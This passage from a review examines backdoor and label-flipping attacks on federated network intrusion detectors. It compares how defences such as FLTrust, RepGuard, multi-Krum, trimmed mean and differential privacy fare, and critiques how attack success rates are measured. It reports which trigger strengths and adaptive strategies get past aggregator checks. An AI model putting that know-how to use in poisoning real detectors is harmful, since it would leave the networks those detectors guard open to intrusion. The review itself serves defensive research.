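This defence needs the clean root set. When Aljumaily and colleagues instead used the previous round's combined update as the reference, attackers who had influenced that update could bias the next round's test in their favour. With two attackers, the aggregator rejected 85% of honest updates and macro-F1 fell to 0.012.

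### Strong triggers defeat trust scores

Tusar and Sazid tested defences that rely on a root set, including FLTrust and their own RepGuard. RepGuard scores the members' models, discards the lowest-scoring members, and mixes the remaining updates with one computed on the root set. The mixing appears to matter most, because the average attack success rate rose from 0.49 to 0.71 without it, although individual runs varied widely.

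RepGuard and FLTrust work when the trigger is weak. At a trigger magnitude of 0.5, RepGuard cut the attack success rate from 0.40 to 0.10, and FLTrust cut it to 0.23. At magnitudes of 2 and above, neither made a practical difference.

At a magnitude of 5, the outcome depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | ASR, RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
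| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.570 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, RepGuard raised macro-F1 from FedAvg's 0.296 to 0.683 but did not weaken the backdoor. The attackers in this study also reversed updates, so a defence could repair the damage from those updates and still leave the trigger working. On NF-ToN-IoT, the defended detectors were more accurate than the undefended one and apparently also learned the trigger better.

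Trust scores lowered the attack success rate on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. One variant of RepGuard lowered it further than FLTrust did, to 0.400, but the difference wasn't statistically significant over six runs ($p = 0.20$). All the detectors performed poorly on this dataset, which is 96% benign, and the best had a macro-F1 of 0.212.

In both the oilfield study and Tusar and Sazid's, comparing members with a root set didn't reliably stop a strong trigger. The oilfield filter let through a trigger of 4.0 every time, and in Tusar and Sazid's study FLTrust did little against one of 5.0 on two of three datasets. Trimmed mean did stop a large trigger in the oilfield study. Tusar and Sazid's results don't contradict this, because they list Krum and trimmed mean among their baselines but don't report results for either.

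The triggers also differ. The oilfield sites overwrote the three least informative of 80 features, while Tusar and Sazid's attackers added a fixed amount to the first few columns, regardless of what they contained. If honest members also rely on the weights for those columns, the attackers' values won't always be the most extreme, and trimming would probably remove fewer of them. Running trimmed mean on Tusar and Sazid's data would test this.

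The trigger results also suggest that operators could cap each feature at the top of its usual range before passing it to the detector, which would force attackers to use weaker triggers. None of these studies tested this. Capping could also make floods harder to detect, because detectors often recognise them by their extreme values, and it would effectively delete any yes/no feature that is rarely "yes".

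### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. A smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means a stronger privacy guarantee. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the trainer clips each example's contribution and adds noise at every training step. One might expect this to weaken a backdoor too, because the backdoor comes from a small number of examples.

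Tusar and Sazid found only a small effect:

| $\varepsilon$ | ASR | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (strongest privacy) | 0.73 | 0.623 |
| 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.653 |
| 2.14 | 0.77 | 0.637 |
| 16.5 (weakest privacy) | 0.90 | 0.654 |

With differentially private training, the attack success rate was still 0.73 at the strongest privacy setting. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single example, but a dishonest member can supply thousands with the same trigger. Members also run this training themselves, so a dishonest one could skip it.

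The oilfield experiment instead added noise to the average, where the attackers couldn't avoid it. At a noise level of 1, $\varepsilon$ was 41, which is too large to guarantee much privacy, so Aljumaily and colleagues present the noise only as a rough defence against backdoors.

### When members record different traffic

Trimmed mean and multi-Krum rely on honest updates being similar to one another. In *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024) tested a case where they differ. They divided N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine IoT devices infected with Mirai and a similar botnet, among 20 members, six of which labelled their attack traffic as benign.

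The table gives the share of attacks that the shared detector classified as benign. In the last column, half the members had no attack traffic.

| Aggregator | Same mix for all | Very uneven (Dirichlet 0.1) | Half without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 14% | 15% | 51% |
| Median | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 11% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 1% | 53% | 77% |
| pFL-IDS | 1% | 7% | 1% |

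Multi-Krum was almost perfect when all the members had the same mix of traffic. On the uneven data it did worse than having no defence. (The researchers had set it to expect five attackers rather than six, which may have hurt it a little.)

In the last column, the defences do harm even without an attacker. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that trimmed mean and multi-Krum missed nearly half of all attacks when every member was honest, because so many members had no examples of attacks to train on. The same problem could arise in any group of companies where only a few have suffered a particular attack.

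The oilfield experiment found a similar bias. Multi-Krum accepted only 41% of updates from the most unusual third of honest sites, compared with 94% from the most typical third. A strict limit on update length is no fairer. When Aljumaily and colleagues lowered the limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the reference, the filter rejected 43.5% of honest updates, most often those from unusual sites.

Thein and colleagues' own defence, pFL-IDS, first tries to make honest members' models more alike. Each member's network has a shared body and two output layers. The member trains one output layer with a loss function that compensates for how common each class is in its data, so that a member with few attacks in its data still learns to recognise them.

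The aggregator then looks for poisoned models in two steps:

1. It averages all the models and compares the final layer of each with that average. It treats models that lean strongly towards the average as suspect, on the theory that a successful attack has pulled the average towards itself.
2. It takes the median of the remaining models as a picture of honest behaviour, compares every model with it, and excludes those that don't match.

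This defence needs no root set, which helps where clean traffic is hard to get. It kept the ASR for this kind of label flipping at or below 7% with 30% dishonest members. At 40%, it failed against an attack in which the dishonest members all submitted the same meaningless model.

Thein and colleagues didn't test the defence against a trigger backdoor. Its first step would probably do little against one, since a backdoor that barely changes a member's model doesn't move the average far. The paper also gives two formulas with opposite signs for combining the comparisons, so anyone rebuilding the defence would have to work out which is right.

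RepGuard shows the reverse pattern. Tusar and Sazid varied how unevenly they divided CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a trigger of magnitude 1:

| Dirichlet parameter | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | ASR, RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (most uneven) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 10 (nearly even) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

RepGuard helped most on the most uneven data and hardly at all on nearly even data. It also resisted the attack better than FLTrust as the number of attackers grew. With four attackers among ten members, the ASR was 0.64 with RepGuard and 1.00 with FLTrust. But RepGuard keeps only $n - 2f$ members, which leaves two of the ten if the aggregator expects four attackers. The results varied a lot between the six runs (the 0.48 figure has a standard deviation of 0.31), so the exact trend is uncertain.

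### Testing each member's model

An aggregator with labelled test data can check how well each member's model performs instead of comparing updates. In WeiDetect, by Sameera K. M. and colleagues, the aggregator computes each model's F1 score on that data, fits a Weibull distribution to the scores, and keeps a fixed number of models that rank highest on the fitted curve.

A model's position on the curve rises with its F1 score, so the curve doesn't change the ranking. In effect, WeiDetect averages the models with the best F1 scores and drops the others.

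WeiDetect can work well against label flipping. In the CIC-Darknet2020 test where FLAME failed, it kept recall for the targeted class at 73%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it kept recall above 91% however many labels the attackers flipped. With Krum, recall on the same data fell from about 86% to 14% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 50%.

WeiDetect also resisted attackers who altered the features of one class but left its labels correct. On CIC-Darknet2020, altering a tenth of the records cut recall for that class from 76% to 4% under FedAvg, while WeiDetect held it at 75%.

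None of these tests measured whether attacks could pass as benign. All eight classes in the paper's version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are attacks, so flipping a label only turns one attack into another, and the detector would still raise an alarm. The same principle should work against attacks labelled as benign if the aggregator's data contain enough examples of the targeted attack. It wouldn't work against triggers, because a backdoored model can have an excellent F1 score on clean data.

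Some defences avoid this problem by testing models with the attacker's own trigger, which a real operator wouldn't know.

### Screening traffic and repairing the detector

Defences can also look for poison earlier, in the training data. SecFedNIDS (2022) screens members' training traffic as well as checking their models. According to Sameera K. M. and colleagues, the model check uses only the most important parameters, which makes large models easier to compare.

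Screening traffic suits cases where hacked devices sit behind honest gateways, because the gateways' operators have the recorded traffic and want to find the poison. A dishonest member would skip the screening, so it is a useful addition to the aggregator's checks but can't replace them.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) repairs a detector after training. It works on networks whose neurons are either off or pass on their input in proportion, as in many common designs. For any single flow, such a network behaves like a linear formula, so one can calculate how much each feature contributed to the verdict. The method then proceeds as follows:

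1. It calculates these contributions for flows that the detector calls benign, and groups flows with similar contributions.
2. It finds the features whose contributions differ most between the largest group and the others. An analyst decides whether they look like a trigger.
3. It identifies the connections from the suspicious features to the first hidden layer that the triggered flows use, and sets those weights to zero.

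In the test that used a high time-to-live (TTL) value as the trigger, all 3,233 flows in the second group had the value 66. The repair raised detection of malicious flows that carried the trigger from 5.2% to 90.9%, the same rate as for malicious flows without it. When the trigger used two TTL features, the repair raised detection from 0% to 90.5%. Neither repair required retraining.

The researchers planted these backdoors in a centrally trained detector, and both triggers used fixed values. A trigger that varies from flow to flow might not form a clear group. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, and the researchers note that a federation may not have any. If a dishonest member planted the backdoor, only that member has the triggered records.

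When a device is hacked, by contrast, its gateway has recorded the triggered traffic and could search it. The aggregator could then repair the shared model, although the backdoor might return while the poisoned data remain in use. Operators could also look for such groups in live traffic, but by then the attacker would already be using the trigger.

### Results by type of attack

The table gives ASRs on network traffic unless otherwise noted. A dash means none of the studies discussed here reports a result. Ranges cover different datasets, trigger strengths and divisions of the data, so rows from different studies aren't directly comparable.

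| Defence | Malware traffic from hacked devices | Targeted label flipping | Trigger backdoor, plain update | Backdoor, enlarged update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering into two groups | 100% at a 20% data rate | – | – | – |
| Clipping and noise | 100% at a 20% data rate | – | 99% (with filter) | 16% (with filter) |
| FLAME | – | Recall for the flipped class fell to 0 in the worst case | – | 0% (Mirai traffic, no separate trigger) |
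| Trimmed mean | – | 6% to 100% | 5% | 6% |
| Multi-Krum | – | 1% to 77% | 40% on average, all or nothing | Under 1% |
| Norm and cosine filter | – | Rejects 87% of updates | 100% | 87% |
| Filter, clipping, noise (1) and aggregate limit | – | – | 15% | Under 1% |
| FLTrust | – | – | 23% to 100% | – |
| RepGuard | – | – | 10% to 100% | – |
| DP-SGD | – | – | 73% to 90% | – |
| WeiDetect | – | Recall for a single flipped class stayed at 73% or more | – | – |
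| pFL-IDS | – | 1% to 7% | – | – |
| Removal of active paths | – | – | About 9% afterwards, central training only | – |

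## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

If one paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and another reports 40%, the gap may reflect different ways of counting as much as different attacks. Some researchers count unmodified malware, others count malicious inputs that carry a trigger, and many don't report how many of the same inputs the detector would have missed if it had not been poisoned. The choice of dataset and the number of runs can also change the figure.

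### What the rate counts

The 2020 attack on DÏoT and the oilfield attack by Aljumaily and colleagues both had a reported ASR of 100%, but the two rates measure different things. The DÏoT attack used no trigger, so its ASR is the share of ordinary Mirai traffic that the poisoned detector accepted without modification. Aljumaily and colleagues counted attack flows only after adding a trigger to them, so their rate applies only if an attacker can add that trigger, which may be impossible with real packets.

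Poisoning can also account for very different shares of the same 100% ASR. The original DÏoT detector caught all of Mirai's scanning but missed about two thirds of the windows in which an infected device was waiting for commands. If the detector in the 2020 study behaved similarly without poisoning, poisoning would account for the whole ASR on scanning traffic but only about a third of it on waiting traffic.

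### Subtracting what an honest detector misses

*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), the study of drones that detect fake GPS signals, corrects for this with a measure called backdoor lift:

$$\text{lift} = \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{honest}}.$$

Both rates use the same triggered inputs, and the honest model comes from a training run with the same random seed but no attacker.

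In the main test, two of ten simulated drones set the signal strength in 40% of their fake-signal records to a typical genuine value and labelled those records genuine. They also tripled their updates. The poisoned detector then accepted 87.8% of fake signals with the trigger. But the honest detector accepted 63.7% of the same signals, so the lift was

$$0.8782 - 0.6367 = 0.2415.$$

Almost three quarters of the apparent success would have occurred without an attacker. The honest detector's miss rate on triggered signals also limits how large the lift can be. Here the maximum lift was 0.363, and the attack achieved about two thirds of it. If the honest detector had missed only 5% of the triggered signals, the maximum would have been 0.95, and a lift of 0.24 would have been a much weaker result.

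Lift doesn't show whether the detector learned the trigger or simply became more lenient. The study also reports how many fake signals each detector caught without the trigger, which allows a fuller comparison:

| Share of fake signals accepted | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest detector | 47.1% | 63.7% | 16.6 points |
| Poisoned detector | 63.6% | 87.8% | 24.2 points |

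Even without the trigger, poisoning raised the share of fake signals that the detector accepted by 16.5 points. Adding the trigger raised that share by 16.6 points for the unpoisoned detector and 24.2 points for the poisoned one, so only about 8 points of the increase depend on combining poisoning with the trigger. The rest looks like a general loss of sensitivity. If the test data kept the study's 60/40 mix of genuine and fake signals, the reported accuracies imply that false alarms fell from about 17% to 9% with poisoning. Setting both detectors to the same false alarm rate before comparing them would remove much of this loss of sensitivity.

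A low lift doesn't mean a detector is good. The study's full defence reduced the lift to −0.027, slightly better than with no attack, but the defended detector still accepted 61% of the triggered fakes.

### An honest member or an absent one

Researchers also have to decide what data to include when training the unpoisoned model used for comparison. If only one member has recorded a certain attack, it can hide that attack by labelling it benign, but it could also withhold the recordings.

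*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* shows how much withholding training data could weaken a detector. The study trained detectors without poisoning, left out one family of attacks at a time, and tested them on the missing family at a target false alarm rate of 1%. Averaged over six families, a random forest caught 76.2% of the unfamiliar attack flows, but two neural networks caught only 25.8% and 22.8%.

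The neural networks therefore missed about three quarters of these flows without any poisoning. If a dishonest member raised that to 100%, the lift would be about 0.25 compared with a federation the member had never joined. This difference measures what poisoning adds to withholding the data. The lift could be close to 1 compared with a federation in which the member had labelled its recordings correctly, which measures the harm when a useful member turns dishonest. A paper should specify which comparison it uses.

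### When a poor detector looks safe

A low ASR can also come from a detector that works badly, which is how Tusar and Sazid explain their undefended ASR of 0.33 on NF-ToN-IoT. That dataset has seven classes, so a detector that guessed at random would label about one attack in seven as benign. Its ASR would be about 0.14, which would make a useless detector look well protected. Tusar and Sazid don't report how a detector trained without poisoning handles the same triggered flows, so readers can't calculate the lift.

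### What the defence is told in advance

Tusar and Sazid say that several faults in earlier experiments, including an earlier version of their own, made defences look more effective than they are. They don't count how many studies have each fault, so it is unclear how common the faults are.

The most serious problem is giving a defence the attacker's exact trigger. To measure the effect, Tusar and Sazid built a version of RepGuard that writes the trigger into clean records held by the aggregator. It then runs each member's model on those records and lowers the score of any model whose prediction changes to "benign". This test cut the attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.12 ($p = 0.016$ over six runs), with hardly any change in macro-F1.

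A test can also favour a defence by giving it information about the attack. The aggregator in the drone study isn't told which feature carries the trigger, so it tests eight features in turn, inserting the 75th percentile of the genuine values into fake-signal records. The attackers use the same percentile, so the defence is effectively given the trigger's value. A fairer test would include triggers with other values.

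Some defences have to be configured with the number of attackers. In the drone study, multi-Krum was set for two. The lift was 0.006 with two attackers, but 0.161 with three and 0.284 with four. An operator who has to guess the number can't rely on the two-attacker result.

A related problem arises if researchers take the root set, the aggregator's clean reference data, from the members' own training data. The reference will then resemble honest updates more closely than a real operator's would. Tusar and Sazid keep the two separate. Aljumaily and colleagues do too, by withholding 1,500 flows, but these come from the same dataset as the members' traffic. An oilfield operator might have to record its root set on a test network with different equipment. Labelling errors in the root set can also weaken detection. In the drone study, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the share of dishonest submissions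 that the aggregator flagged from 100% to 83%.

Test data can also leak into the preparation of the training data. Researchers often standardise a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate both statistics from all the rows, the test rows influence the model's inputs. The effect is probably small when a large dataset is split at random, because both parts have similar averages, but it could matter more for rare values or when the test traffic comes from a later date.

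Aljumaily and colleagues used all their sampled rows, including the test rows, to choose the 80 features. They expect this to make every aggregation rule look slightly better without changing how the rules compare. They also set their filter's length limit using one of the ten runs on which they later evaluated it.

### Attackers that don't really attack

In one test in the drone study, the attackers trained their models to respond to the aggregator's checks as honest models would. This training undid their own backdoor. Even without any defence, the lift fell to −0.143, meaning that the supposedly poisoned detector missed fewer triggered signals than the honest one. The low lift with the defence in place is therefore weak evidence that the defence can stop a capable adaptive attacker.

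Aljumaily and colleagues found and corrected a similar weakness in their own experiment. Their filter accepts updates that point somewhat away from the reference, but their first adaptive attacker never used this tolerance. They repeated the adaptive tests with an attacker that did, and macro-F1 under the filter was lower than with the first attacker by 0.034 with two dishonest sites and by 0.075 with three. This attack aimed to degrade the detector's overall performance rather than plant a backdoor, but backdoor tests should also check that the attack works without the defence and uses whatever deviation the defence allows.

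### One run, three runs or six

Random seeds determine how the data are divided, how the models are initialized and sometimes which clients are malicious. Tusar and Sazid first used three seeds, then six. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a large and statistically significant advantage seen with three seeds disappeared with six.

On the most unevenly divided data, RepGuard's average attack success rate rose from 0.36 with three random seeds to 0.48 with six. If the six included the original three, the three new runs averaged 0.60.

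Even six runs leave a lot of uncertainty. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, RepGuard's best variant improved on FLTrust by 0.186, with a p-value of 0.20. If that p-value comes from a paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −0.14 to 0.51, so the variant could be slightly worse than FLTrust or far better. With that much variation between runs, a study would need about two dozen runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

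More runs don't help if a paper reports only their average. Multi-Krum's results against the plain oilfield backdoor were all-or-nothing. Their average is 0.401, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.77, but none of the ten runs falls inside that interval.

Suppose an attacker needs five triggered flows to reach their target. If a defence lets each flow through independently with a probability of 40%, all five pass about 1% of the time:

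$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01.$$

An average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.4 can describe two different defences. One lets through about 40% of attack attempts in every federation. The other fails completely in 40% of federations and works perfectly in the rest, so five attempts against the same federation all succeed 40% of the time. Plotting the ASR for each run would show the difference.

### Errors in the traffic data

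Several of the experiments use CIC-IDS-2017 or its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) traced many errors in CIC-IDS-2017 to the software that turned its packets into flows. A TCP connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the software closed the flow after the first signal. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

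The dataset's creators also labelled flows by address and time. A connection from an attacker's machine during an attack therefore counted as malicious even if it failed before the attacker sent any data. Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows, relabelled the failed attempts and trained a random forest on each version:

| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Recall, original | Recall, corrected |
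|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Weighted average, all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Correcting the data left the average unchanged but changed the botnet result. On the original data, an unpoisoned detector missed 55% of botnet flows, so anyone measuring a botnet backdoor could report an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 55% before adding any poison. On the corrected data, that baseline would be at most 1%. The original classifier had also learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic, so a backdoor planted in it might not work the same way in a detector that had learned to recognise actual botnet traffic.

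Another audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, reports out-of-order packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Engelen and colleagues found flow-construction errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 too, and *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines both datasets in more detail. A later survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), describes the quality of both as inadequate.

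Corrected datasets can still contain exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows from a corrected release of CIC-IDS-2017 for these reasons. If copies of one flow end up in both the training and test data, the test partly measures memorization.

Similar flows from the same session cause a milder version of this problem. When the study trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the share of known attacks that one neural network missed rose from less than 0.1% to 3.8%. The study tested only unpoisoned detectors, but a random split could also make a backdoor look more reliable than it would be on later attack traffic.

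### When the dataset does the attacker's work

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven datasets and found questionable design choices in all of them. Merzouk and colleagues tested 196 trigger features on two of these datasets, ToN-IoT and UNSW-NB15.

In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and time-to-live (TTL) features alone separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, because of how the dataset's creators set up the test network. Flood and colleagues changed attack records to look like UDP traffic with benign TTL values. This simple edit evaded every model they tested, even though none had been poisoned. A published evasion method succeeded only 16.6% of the time against a decision tree.

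Much of the success of a trigger that changes protocol-related fields in UNSW-NB15 may therefore come from the dataset. Merzouk's strongest trigger, a value in the connection-state field, is consistent with this because it got more than 64% of attacks past an unpoisoned detector. The dataset may also explain why source TTL was the weakest trigger. If high TTL values are typical of attacks in UNSW-NB15, setting the TTL to its maximum would make a flow look more malicious.

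Some test data also lacks variety. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 target one web page, so about 97% of the server's replies are almost the same size. Thousands of nearly identical flows test a detector little more than a few would, and a poisoned detector will tend to accept either all of them or none. An ASR near 0% or 100% on such a class is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate on an equal number of varied flows.

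Studies that name the same dataset may use different data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers divide CIC-IDS-2017 into classes differently and sometimes leave classes out. In federated research, Tusar and Sazid's version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 13 classes, while the version used to test WeiDetect has eight.

### Simulated members and real networks

For most of these federations, including the oilfield one, the researchers divided a single dataset among imaginary members. The drone study divided recordings from a single GPS receiver among ten drones.

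Even with a Dirichlet split, a port scan at one site comes from the same network and tools as a port scan at another. This probably helps defences, because honest updates differ less than they would in a real deployment. It may also help attackers, because a trigger that works on one site's traffic will work on every site's.

The drone study shows how sensitive a defence can be to differences in the data each device holds. When all the drones had the same mix of genuine and fake signals, the aggregator flagged every dishonest submission. When the share of fake signals varied from 19% to 59% between drones, it flagged only 8% of them, and when the share varied from 12% to 72%, it flagged none. Taking the median of the updates still gave some protection, with lifts of 0.065 and 0.100. All the signals came from one receiver, so real drones might differ more.

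The poisoning experiments described so far used recorded traffic and simulated federations, not detectors guarding working networks. DÏoT was tested in real homes for a week, but for detection and false alarms, not poisoning. This lack of field evidence doesn't show that real federations are safe or that nobody has attacked one. Victims of a backdoor might notice only that the detector had missed an intrusion, and companies have little reason to publish such incidents.

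### The minimum for a convincing test

Tusar and Sazid ask future studies to vary the trigger's size, test defences that don't know the trigger, calculate any privacy guarantee properly, and compare methods over several seeds. This would prevent many of the problems above, but it doesn't require an honest detector's ASR, which their own study lacks. The main trigger experiments each leave something out:

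| Study | Honest detector's ASR | Runs per setting | Trigger sizes | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Not reported | 10 | One | 1 |
| Tusar and Sazid | Not reported | 6 | Several | 3 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | For one trigger | 100 | One per feature | 1 |
| Drone study | Yes | 3 | One per feature | 1 |

A convincing test should report at least the following:

- **Detection with and without poison.** The paper should give the share of attacks that the honest and poisoned detectors call benign, with and without the trigger, for each attack class and at the same false alarm rate. The honest figures require one extra training run per seed.
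- **Every run.** Readers need the individual results, with the same seeds for every defence, so that they can see whether a defence always works or sometimes fails completely.
- **The attacker's means.** This includes the number of dishonest members, their share of the weight, the size of the trigger and whether real packets can produce it. Since Lavaur and colleagues found that the effect of label flipping depends on the training settings, the paper should vary those too.
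- **The defender's knowledge.** The paper should specify where the root set comes from and whether the defence knows the trigger or the number of attackers. It should also include an adaptive attacker whose backdoor works when there is no defence.
- **The data.** The paper should name the exact version of the dataset, list any corrections and the number of flows per class, and test on later traffic than it trains on. At least one test should use members whose traffic comes from different networks.
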